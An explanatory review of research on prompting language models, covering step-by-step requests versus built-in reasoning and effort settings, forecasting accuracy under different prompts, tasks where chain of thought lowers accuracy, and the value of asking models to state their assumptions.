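Ariel and colleagues compared step-by-step prompting with built-in reasoning on eight open-weight models whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. On MATH-500, average accuracy was 53.3% when the models were asked only for the answer, 90.2% with prompted steps and 85.5% with built-in reasoning. Built-in reasoning scored lower mainly because some models hit the output length limit before answering, which counted as an error. Models that rarely hit the limit did better with built-in reasoning than with prompted steps. Either method alone therefore gave most of the improvement. The experiment did not test the two together, as happens when a user asks a model already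 in reasoning mode to think step by step.

For that case, Ariel and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. It found that the phrase still helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but had negligible benefit for dedicated reasoning models.

The developers' advice mostly agrees. In its older guide for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI called "think step by step" unnecessary, but also told developers to state limits, such as a budget of $500, and to describe what a successful answer would contain. In its *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5, a later model but no longer the newest, OpenAI warns against "step-by-step process guidance" unless the exact path matters, because it can narrow the model's search and make its answers mechanical. The warning is about prompts that dictate the steps, such as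 one that tells the model to inspect A, then inspect B, then compare every field. "Think step by step" doesn't dictate what the steps are, so the warning doesn't really apply to it.

According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, current Claude models decide for each message whether to think and how much, and adding "Please think hard before responding." encourages them to think on that turn. If a question involves calculation and Claude would otherwise have answered it without thinking, adding the sentence could restore the large gains of the early experiments. Anthropic gives no accuracy figures. It warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording and advises developers to run a sample of their own requests with and without the added sentence.

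### Words and settings

Anthropic and OpenAI both give developers a more direct control, called effort, which they set separately from the message. Anthropic recommends choosing the effort level first and adding instructions in words only if the model still thinks too much or too little. The levels have the same names at both companies, though not every model offers all of them:

| Effort | OpenAI's suggested use | Effect on Claude |
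|---|---|---|
| Low | Planning, search and drafting where speed and cost matter | Minimises thinking and skips it on simple tasks |
| Medium | Most work that involves planning and judgement | Thinks moderately and may skip simple queries |
| High | Hard reasoning and complex debugging | Thinks on most requests that would benefit |
| Xhigh | Long research and agent tasks, if tests show a benefit | Thinks more readily and in more depth |
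| Max | The most complex tasks | Thinks with no limit on length |

An effort setting and a phrase in the prompt differ partly in degree. On Claude, the effort value goes into the prompt as text, and Anthropic describes it as soft guidance that guarantees neither thinking nor a particular number of tokens. But a setting applies to every message until someone changes it, whereas a phrase affects one message and can be outweighed by the rest of it. In Anthropic's coding tool, effort influences not only thinking but also how many files Claude reads and how much it checks its work, according to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. OpenAI also offers a separate "pro" mode on some models, which does more work on the same question at any given effort level.

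Changing the reasoning setting has better evidence behind it than adding a step-by-step phrase. When Minami and colleagues varied the setting on their quantum questions, accuracy rose consistently from the minimal level to the high one. Much of the improvement came from the first step, from minimal to low, and further increases helped less and less. OpenAI warns that at higher effort a model may overthink and give a worse answer if the instructions conflict or the task has no clear stopping point.

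A few current models still let developers turn thinking off, which recreates conditions close to those of 2022. OpenAI allows it on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic allows it on Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below, but not on Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. Google's flagship doesn't allow it either, according to Ariel and colleagues. If a company runs its customer chat on one of these models with thinking off and asks for one-line answers to save money, it has good reason to request written steps whenever a question involves a calculation.

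## Forecasts and other judgements where the request helps little or does harm

Most of the questions in the last section had known answers. Nobody yet knows whether a second shop will pay for itself, so a model that gives an opinion has to weigh incomplete and sometimes conflicting evidence. As *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out, forecasts also call for judgement under limited information, but researchers can score them objectively once the outcome is known. That makes forecasting a good test of analytical prompts, because researchers don't have to define good judgement before measuring it.

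### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$ if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses 0.25 as the score of a forecaster with no skill.

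The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If an event's real chance is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. The term $q(1-q)$ is the part that no forecaster can remove. For a fair coin it is 0.25, and no amount of reasoning will lower it.

### A test of 38 prompts

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models without built-in reasoning (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B). The 100 yes-or-no questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and all resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. One asked whether X would declare bankruptcy in 2024, and another whether the airport at Clermont-Ferrand would be warmer on 15 December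 than on 8 December.

The control prompt asked only for a probability in a fixed format, and the other 37 each added or changed something. The step-by-step prompt told the model to explain its reasoning at each stage. "Pros and cons" asked for reasons on both sides. The premortem asked the model to imagine first that the event had happened, then that it hadn't, and to explain how each outcome came about. Others offered a tip or said that the forecast mattered to the user's career.

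Schoenegger and colleagues took the Brier score of each forecast and subtracted the score that the same model got on the same question with the control prompt. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative difference means that the added instruction helped. The table gives the estimates from their main analysis, which allows for differences between questions and between models. The last column shows how far the average forecast was from 50%.

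| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency ("out of 100 similar cases") | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | 15.4 |
| Explicit uncertainty sources | −0.005 | 14.2 |
| Simulated debate | −0.003 | 13.9 |
| Control | 0 | 13.4 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
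| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Only two prompts had a statistically significant effect, and both were harmful. The Bayesian prompt told the model to start from a prior probability and update it with each new piece of information. "Propose, evaluate, select" told the model to propose five answers, assess each one, and choose the best.

With 37 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about two prompts would look significant by luck even if none of them did anything. Schoenegger and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th smallest with $0.05\times k/37$. Step-by-step prompting had the sixth-smallest p-value, about 0.04. That would pass if it were the only prompt in the study, but its threshold here was 0.008. (The paper lists an adjusted p-value of 0.77 for it, whereas correcting once gives 0.25,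 so the researchers seem to have applied the correction twice. It fails either way.)

The step-by-step estimate was not statistically significant, but its margin of error runs from roughly −0.02 to 0, so a modest benefit remains possible. The best of the four models had an average Brier score of 0.208 and the worst 0.227, a gap of 0.019. Step-by-step prompting may have improved scores by about half that gap, while each of the harmful prompts worsened them by more than the full gap.

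Schoenegger and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis that treats every forecast as independent. Three prompts did significantly better than the control: frequency, base rate first, and "step-back", which asks for a guiding principle. Step-by-step prompting narrowly missed significance. This analysis is weaker because four models' answers to the same 100 questions are not 400 independent pieces of evidence. Still, two of the three prompts direct the model to how often similar events have happened, which a general request to reason doesn't do.

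The test also left little room for any prompt to help. The models had no access to news, and some of the questions were close to 50-50. Even the best model did only modestly better than always answering 50%. The control prompt did not forbid written reasoning, so comparing against it may understate what the steps contribute, as with the requested baseline of Ariel and colleagues.

### Bolder forecasts

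Step-by-step prompting moved forecasts further from 50%, and so did both of the harmful prompts. A little algebra shows when this pays off. For a single forecast,

$$(p-o)^2=0.25+(p-0.5)^2-2(p-0.5)(o-0.5)$$

The second term raises the score more the further the forecast is from 50%, whatever the outcome. The third term lowers the score if the forecast was on the correct side of 50% and raises it if the forecast was on the wrong side.

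The means and standard deviations in the paper imply an average penalty for boldness of roughly 0.036 for the control prompt, 0.053 for step by step, 0.063 for Bayesian reasoning and 0.051 for propose, evaluate, select. The penalty for the step-by-step forecasts was about 0.017 higher than for the control, but their plain average Brier score was 0.016 lower, so their extra boldness was mostly in the right direction.

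The penalty for distance from 50% was about 0.027 higher for the Bayesian forecasts, and their average score was 0.025 worse. That is close to what we would expect if the prompt had pushed forecasts away from 50% without adding any information about the outcomes. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the underlying probabilistic reasoning. With the propose, evaluate, select prompt, the score worsened by 0.028, almost twice the increase in the penalty, so those forecasts also matched the outcomes less well.

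A user sees only one forecast and can't tell which of these has happened. A reply that works through a prior and three updates to reach 80% looks better founded than 65% given without reasoning, but on these questions it was usually the worse forecast.

### Combined prompts and early reasoning models

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts on the same questions. Some combined the more promising instructions from the first study, and others came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt writers or from earlier research on forecasting. They also added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini.

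None of the 18 prompts significantly improved accuracy. The best estimate, −0.009, was for a prompt that combined all the successful instructions drawn from research on human judgement. Adding "base rate first" to the step-by-step instruction gave an estimate of 0.000. These combinations even had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had chosen their component instructions for doing well on the same 100 questions.

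One prompt did significant harm (+0.023). Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, wrote it to take the model through a series of conditional odds. Evidently, a procedure can work for expert forecasters without helping a language model.

Schoenegger and colleagues report largely identical effects when they included the reasoning models. Built-in reasoning did not give those models an advantage either, with o1 averaging 0.216 and o1-mini 0.217, compared with 0.208 for GPT-4o.

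### Newer models

All of those models date from 2024. In June 2025 Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, reported on a program that searches for better forecasting prompts. His control prompt already asked for a lot of analysis, including the outcome if nothing changed and a scenario for each answer. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on having the model argue for and against its forecast. Forecasts were scored on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and the maximum is 38.8. The program's best prompts raised GPT-4.1-nano from −6.4 to 11.7 and GPT-4.1 from 15.0 to 21.5. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model for which he ran the search, scored 20.3 with the control prompt and at most 18.1 with the new ones. Only GPT-4.1-nano's gain was clearly larger than the margins of error.

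Wilson scored these forecasts against the predictions of Metaculus users because the events had not yet happened. The improvement did not hold in a live tournament that autumn, where the new GPT-4.1 prompt averaged 2.8 points per question against the control's 4.7 over about 350 questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* (2026), a Metaculus review. The review also found that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did badly in both rounds of the search, though the sample was small. Choosing a frontier model made more difference than the prompt. Among prize-winning entrants, those who calculated base rates rigorously tended to score higher, which fits the hint in the 2024 data but is only a correlation.

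Comparing a model's forecasts with and without reasoning gives a cleaner measure of what reasoning adds. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an open model trained for forecasting. They gave it news articles with each question and, in one condition, forced it to answer immediately. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and hardly changed the model's stated confidence. Ariel and colleagues found that written steps helped far more on mathematics, compared with a similar baseline of forced answers. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a weak baseline does not explain why steps appear to help so little in forecasting.

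The gain was small even where the model was least certain. Sarfati and colleagues sorted the questions by how much the model's immediate answers to each one varied. In the third with the most variation, accuracy rose from 9% to 13%. The articles rarely contained the correct answer to those questions, and the researchers conclude that such questions need more evidence rather than more tokens.

More reasoning seems to help when the model can use it to gather evidence. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) had GPT-5.4 forecast 90 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with web search available. When the model thought and searched without a set procedure, its forecasts were markedly worse at low reasoning effort than at higher effort. A structured procedure that broke each question into factors and directed the searches towards them did better at every effort level, and its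 forecasts were only slightly worse at low effort. It also used fewer searches at medium and high effort. Unlike "think step by step", such a procedure controls what information the model looks for.

Estimates of present facts show a similar pattern. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and to give each estimate a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value. Nine of the models could reason at different effort levels. More effort helped GPT-5.2, whose typical error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium and 37% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's error stayed at about 23% throughout, and more effort brought no consistent gain across all the models.

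The ranges were far too narrow, containing the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort level. Higher effort widened them somewhat, but not enough to significantly change how often they were right. A user who asks a model to reason carefully and give a range shouldn't expect a "95% sure" range to be right 95% of the time.

### Tasks on which steps do harm

Written steps can also lower accuracy by a lot. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested chain of thought on six kinds of task, drawn from psychology, on which verbal thinking makes people perform worse. For example, people who describe a face in words become worse at picking it out of a line-up. Chain of thought generally made models perform worse on three of the six.

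In one test, each model was given 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. Strings that broke the rules differed from valid ones by a single letter. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% with chain of thought, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the other models lost between 2 and 9 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change.

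This task also produced the paper's best-known figure, a drop of 36.3 percentage points for o1-preview. Liu and colleagues couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so they compared its score of 57.7% on a subset of 440 problems with GPT-4o's 94.0% for direct answers. Some of the gap could come from other differences between the models. However, GPT-4o's own score fell from 94.0% to 62.5% with chain of thought, so most of the drop appears without changing the model.

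In the second task, matching faces, all six vision models did worse with chain of thought, five of them significantly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. The researchers had given all the faces in a problem the same describable features, such as hair colour and age group, so a written description was little help in telling them apart.

The third case shows most clearly how reasoning step by step can mislead a model. Models had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the group for eight of the ten, and the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to get every vehicle right when it answered directly, but 12.5 with chain of thought, out of a maximum of 15. With chain of thought it kept getting only about eight right, evidently because it applied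 the one-feature rule to the exceptions too, even though the right answers were already in the conversation. Firmly telling it to match the plates removed the problem.

The other three tasks did not show consistent harm. Chain of thought made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water. When models had to spot logical inconsistencies, GPT-4o's score rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of problems, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. Chain of thought mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81% to 95% when the best apartment was much better than the others.

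The gain on the apartment task is weak support for asking for steps when people bring a similar decision to a chat model. The "best" apartment was the one with the highest average rating, using ratings that GPT-4o had given each feature for a typical tenant. Once those ratings are fixed, finding the best apartment is a matter of addition, which working in steps helps with. A real tenant first has to decide how much each feature, such as a balcony, is worth to them.

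Liu and colleagues showed that such harm can be predicted. They drew 100,000 random samples from the comparisons collected by Sprague and colleagues, and none had an average drop as large as the one across their own six tasks. Because they chose those tasks knowing that people do badly on them, their results can't show how common the harm is.

Newer models can still lose accuracy on some questions when they think longer. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped on questions about what a speaker means socially but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often on questions about other people's beliefs when their reasoning was longer. The length was probably part of the cause, because limiting thinking tokens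 reduced the failures, though models may also reason longer on harder questions.

### Asking for more thought, or for alternatives

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, tested instructions similar to those people type into chat models. They trained Resonance-8B, a small reasoning model, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction, then told it to commit to its first well-supported answer, to consider alternatives before finalising, or to think more.

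At the first stage of training, the model wrote 488 tokens on average without any of the instructions, 451 when told to commit and 651 when told to think more. "Consider alternatives" made phrases like "wait" and "let me reconsider" more than twice as frequent. None of the three instructions improved accuracy at any of the three training stages, and most lowered it by up to about one point.

The cause is probably this model's training. It had learned from the reasoning of a larger model, Kimi K3, and only 11% of those examples contained any such phrase, so it could write the phrases without having learned to reconsider usefully. A frontier model with different training might respond better, but Aneesh and colleagues didn't try these instructions on one.

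*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* covers a task closer to an analytical question. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave models a research goal and two competing ideas from machine learning, and asked which had performed better on a benchmark. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

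Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason first lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%. Turning on Qwen3-8B's trained reasoning raised its accuracy from 20.1% to 25.3%, and GPT-5 improved from 57.7% at low effort to 61.1% at high effort. Mule and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason benefit more reliably from reasoning, and that only prompting for steps can lower accuracy.

Their other results weaken the second half of that conclusion. Llama got only about 23 fewer of the 869 pairs right when it reasoned first. On two further sets of ideas, reasoning first raised its accuracy, from 3.8% to 18.2% on one and from 12.8% to 36.3% on the other. Its scores without reasoning were so far below 25% that they suggest it was mostly choosing ideas by their position, and writing about both ideas may have reduced that bias.

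Training on known outcomes made much more difference than reasoning did. After training on more than 10,000 pairs with the winners marked, Qwen3-8B reached 77.1% with direct answers, well above GPT-5. A version trained to reason before answering got 71.4%. On one of the further sets, built by another team, the best reasoning version scored 67.5% and the direct one 63.4%, so learning to reason may help when the ideas are less familiar.

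### Reports, advice and strategy

In all of these experiments, researchers checked a short answer against a known result. A market report, a business strategy or advice about a job offer contains many claims and choices, and usually no single fact shows whether it was good. Researchers have to ask people or other models to judge it, as with the free-form responses that Sprague and colleagues tested.

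Those judgements can be misleading too. Mule and colleagues point out that systems for generating research ideas often rely on models to rate how novel or exciting an idea is, and that a novel, well-argued idea can still fail when tried. If asking for steps makes a strategy look more thorough, a judge may rate it higher whether or not it would work better.

A shop owner seeking advice on opening a second shop could turn part of the question into a forecast by asking a model for the probability that the shop will cover its rent within a year. A researcher could collect hundreds of such forecasts and compute a Brier score, but the owner has only one outcome to check. If the forecast is 70% and the shop doesn't cover its rent, the forecast may still have been sound, since about three in ten shops with that forecast should fall short.

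## What it means to state an assumption, and when it helps

A model's estimate that the second shop has a 70% chance of covering its rent depends on assumptions about the street, the season and the owner's prices. Asking the model to state its assumptions should reveal them. But people use "assumption" to mean at least four different things, and how a reader should respond to an assumption depends on which kind it is.

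Suppose a café owner asks, "How much more would I make if I opened on Sundays?"

| Kind of assumption | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition in the question | Opening on Sundays would make more money | Working out whether it would |
| Choice between readings | "Make" refers to profit, not takings | The owner, who knows what they meant |
| Value filled in for missing data | The extra electricity costs nothing | The electricity bill |
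| Unstated premise of the argument | Sunday's customers would not otherwise have come on another day | Evidence about customers, once someone notices the premise |

These kinds of assumption can overlap. Leaving out the customers who switch days is an unstated premise, and it also in effect fills in zero for a number nobody supplied.

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, draw a formal line between the two middle rows of the table. They treat a problem as a set of variables, some constraints that link them, and a target to solve for. If Janet had some eggs and ate one, the number she has left is

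$$y=x_0-x_1,\qquad x_1=1$$

and nobody has said what $x_0$ is. The problem has only one reading, but it can't be solved without that number. An ambiguous problem has several readings, and each of them may have a perfectly good answer. The term "underspecified question" here covers both cases, since both leave out information needed to fix one correct answer.

### Stated and operative assumptions

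A stated assumption is a claim the model says it takes for granted, while an operative assumption is one the answer depends on, whether or not anyone has stated it. One can test whether an assumption is operative by replacing it with a realistic alternative and seeing whether the answer changes.

Say the café expects 120 customers on a Sunday, earns a margin of £3 on each, and would pay £300 in wages. The Sunday gain is then

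$$120\times £3-£300=£60$$

and a model would reasonably recommend opening. Asked for its assumptions, it might list that prices stay the same, that staff are willing to work on Sundays, and that the estimate of 120 is about right. But if 30% of those customers would otherwise have come on Saturday, the café loses the margin on 36 Saturday customers:

$$£60-36\times £3=-£48$$

More generally, if a share $s$ of the Sunday customers would have come on another day anyway, the gain is $60-360s$ pounds a week. This is zero when $s$ is one sixth, or 20 customers out of 120. If $s$ is 0.3, the owner could check all three items on the list, find them correct, and still lose £48 a week.

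The estimate of 120 customers on the list also matters, because with fewer than 100, opening on Sunday would lose money even if nobody switched days. But the owner supplied that number and presumably knows it's a guess. The list helps with this decision only if it includes the assumption that reverses the answer, and adding more of the other assumptions could make that one easier to overlook.

*Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), a benchmark for models that read both text and images, has a marking scheme that rates mistakes in assumptions by their consequences. The severity is 2 for leaving out a minor assumption, 7 for an invalid assumption that changes the approach to the solution, and 10 for one that leads to completely wrong physics, such as ignoring viscosity where it dominates.

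A model can also state an assumption that its answer doesn't depend on. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) deals with enthymemes, which are arguments that leave out a premise. The researchers gave the model DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim and asked it for one, two or three steps to connect them. They used the same method to get premises that contradicted the claim or had no bearing on it. A model can evidently write premises on request, so a plausible premise in a reply is weak evidence that the answer depended on it. To find out whether it did, someone has to change the premise and run the model again.

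### What models do when information is missing

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that models rarely state their assumptions when it matters, which is a reason to ask for them. The researchers gave five open-weight models two versions of each of 142 factual questions. One version was complete, such as a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. The other left out the person or thing the question was about, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The correct answer stayed the same, so to get it right the model had to guess whom or what the user meant.

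| Outcome (% of prompts) | Complete question | Subject left out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9 | 31.8 |
| Wrong answer | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7 | 33.7 |

When questions were missing information, correct answers fell by 28 percentage points. Wrong answers did not become more common overall, because about a third of the responses were requests for the missing information or refusals to answer. Of the answers given, 39.1% were wrong when the question was complete and 52.0% when it was incomplete.

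This was hard to tell from the wording of the answers. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had told the models to answer concisely and kept built-in reasoning off or at its lowest setting, which may have discouraged the models from mentioning assumptions. But people often want short answers, and answers like these are roughly what they would get if they asked for nothing more.

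Guessing can work well, since many of the things users leave out are easy to guess. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task and left out the other ten. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. On average, though, leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6%.

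The requirements the models guessed well were mostly about format, such as opening with a summary. They met 70.7% of the unstated format requirements at that level, but only 22.9% of the conditional ones, which apply only in some situations. For instance, a reminder about visas matters only for a trip abroad. Nothing in a travel plan that omits visas shows that it depends on the traveller having one or not needing one. Stating an assumption would be most useful in cases like this, but these may also be the assumptions a model is least likely to think of when asked for a list.

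The guesses were unstable too. Models' success at meeting a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. Large drops after a model update were also almost twice as common for unstated requirements. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. A user who has learned what a model tends to assume may find that the next version assumes something else.

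Users can't solve the problem by stating every requirement in the prompt, either. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on stated requirements could fall by 19% as more were added, especially with the smaller Llama model. Some requirements also conflicted.

Before a model can state the assumption that matters, it has to identify what information is missing. *QuestBench* tests this on problems with exactly one missing fact. The model must pick, from a list of possible questions, one whose answer would make the problem solvable. Leading models of 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored over 80% on school mathematics but only about 40 to 50% on logic puzzles and on planning how to stack blocks. They often failed to find the missing fact even in problems they could solve when given all the facts.

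The difference between the subjects may come partly from the number of candidates. The mathematics problems had an average of 3.5 variables, compared with 38 in the logic puzzles and 46 in the planning problems. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But a real question is harder in one respect, because it comes with no list of candidates, and the model has to come up with possibilities like "some Sunday customers would have come on Saturday" itself.

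A model may also notice a gap and do little about it. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote two to four times as much on questions with a missing premise as when overthinking well-defined ones. They often identified the gap early but kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant, instead of concluding that something was missing. Models without built-in reasoning gave shorter responses and identified the gap quickly. Asking a reasoning model to state its assumptions might bring a gap or guess from its thinking text into its reply, although the paper didn't test that.

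### When a stated assumption doesn't rescue the answer

Misunderstanding a question matters more when the answer is a long report, because the user may read for ten minutes before finding out that the model answered a different question. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. They collected 203 pairs of first and final queries from three junior researchers who had reworded their questions after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 pairs, the final query contained information that the first one lacked. The most common addition was scope (such as a period or place), followed by technical terms and then preferences about the answer.

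They then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and scored the reports against the requirements of the complete questions. When they removed all the information they could, the score of an agent running on GPT-5.4 fell from 0.610 to 0.215 on one benchmark, and the other two agents' scores fell by a similar proportion. The citations remained about as accurate as before, so a user who checked the sources would have found little wrong with a report that no longer met their needs.

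The agents stated an assumption and carried on in 3% to 16% of runs on that benchmark and in up to 53% of runs on another. In three of the four conditions, these runs lost more quality than runs in which the agent showed no awareness that anything was missing.

That doesn't show that stating assumptions made the reports worse, because the agents chose when to state one. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been more likely to do so when the gap was hard to fill. Some gaps are harmless. When the researchers removed the words "moderate-to-severe" from a question about how a drug treats eczema, the report covered moderate and severe cases anyway and kept its perfect score.

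One of their examples shows how stating an assumption can help even when the assumption is wrong. The original question asked how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches tiny worms. The reworded version said only "a fungus". In its report, the model said it would interpret trapping nets in two related systems, then discussed other worm-trapping fungi and the fruiting bodies of mushrooms. The score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. But a user who read the stated interpretation could have seen the problem at once and named the fungus. The scores measure only the first report, so they leave out this benefit.

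### The cost of checking every premise

An unnoticed assumption can ruin an answer, but having the model look for false assumptions in every question has drawbacks. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) measured these by testing several ways of catching false presuppositions, both on questions that contained one and on sound questions. For example, a question about the year in which Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe contains an obvious false presupposition.

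A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the answer clearly corrected a false presupposition or, if the question was sound, didn't challenge it at all. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's average scores on questions about cancer, answered without reference documents. The averages are calculated from the score distributions in the paper. The last column assumes that 13% of questions contain a false presupposition, the share the researchers found in 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

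| Method | False presupposition | Sound question | Realistic mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Tell the model to look for errors in the question first | 3.16 | 3.90 | 3.80 |
| List the presuppositions and check each one | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
| Decide first whether the question contains a false one | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| Use a prompt tuned on both types of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |

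Looking for errors helped when a question contained one, but it also led the model to dispute sound questions. Sound questions are much more common, so the overall score fell. On these figures, listing and checking presuppositions would score higher than answering directly only if about half of all questions contained a false one. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off across nearly all the models and benchmarks they tested.

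The errors came mainly from checking whether the assumptions were true. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash individual presuppositions about cancer and asked whether each was true, it correctly rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Turning on reasoning lowered the share of true ones it accepted to 22%. On general facts, with web search, it accepted 76% of the true ones. A person who asks a model to challenge their assumptions may therefore find it challenging correct ones.

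The comparison weights every question equally. For a cancer patient, an uncorrected myth may do far more harm than a needless correction. If so, checking is worthwhile even when false presuppositions are less common. Patients also often don't know which premises are false, unlike the experts who write medical benchmark questions. The tuned prompt's result is encouraging, since it caught more false presuppositions than direct answers did and did almost as well on sound questions. But the researchers tuned it by automatic search on questions whose type they knew, which a person typing into a chat window can't do.

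The damage came from rejecting presuppositions, which stating assumptions doesn't require. A model can write "this assumes your sales fell after allowing for the shorter month" and then answer the question. The reader can judge the assumption, and if it's true, they have only had to read one extra sentence.

### Lists that the user can revise

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a system built around that kind of list for people who use models to write code. A programmer might ask for a login system that checks a user's details and returns a session token. The request leaves out how to store passwords, what happens after a failed login, and whether sessions should survive a restart. The code has to handle each of these somehow, so it contains decisions the programmer never made. It may pass its tests and still be wrong, for example because it stores passwords with MD5, an outdated method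 that is easy to crack.

Wu's definition of an implicit assumption is close to that of an operative one. An assumption is implicit if the prompt doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also fit the prompt but make the code behave differently. One can check the last condition by running both versions of the code. Advice about a café can't be tested this way, except for its arithmetic.

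Once the code is finished, the system's model reads it along with the prompt, lists every decision the prompt didn't require, and names a realistic alternative to each. The programmer can then confirm or change each item, and the system rewrites only the code it has linked to the change. In the login example, the programmer keeps four assumptions and replaces MD5 with a stronger method. Since the list comes after the code, any benefit has to come from the revision.

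Wu tested the lists on 180 programming tasks with 676 known assumptions. GPT-4o had written the reference lists of these assumptions, and two experienced developers checked the lists for 30 of the tasks. Wu scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of known assumptions that a model found with the share of its listed items that were on the reference list. The best combination of open models scored 0.66 when an item had to name the same decision as the reference. So the lists had substantial gaps or irrelevant items, even though the models had a prompt written for the purpose and finished code to inspect.

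The form of the request seems to matter. In a pilot on 30 tasks, a plain request to list assumptions scored 0.41, while the structured prompt that asked for alternatives scored 0.59. Asking the model to reason before listing scored 0.56. The plain request is closest to what people add to a chat message.

The best method for linking assumptions to code was also imperfect, marking roughly the right lines for 64% of the human-checked assumptions. Rewriting only the linked parts changed less code than the alternatives, but the system handled changes that affect other parts of the program less well. These tests cover finding, locating and revising assumptions, but they don't measure how often a programmer reading the list would spot the wrong assumption.

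### Comparing prompts with and without the request

One way to test the instruction "state your assumptions" would be to ask a model the same underspecified questions with and without it. The experiment would score the first answer, check whether the list included the assumption the answer depends on, and score the second answer after a user had read the list and replied. Few studies directly compare even the first answers.

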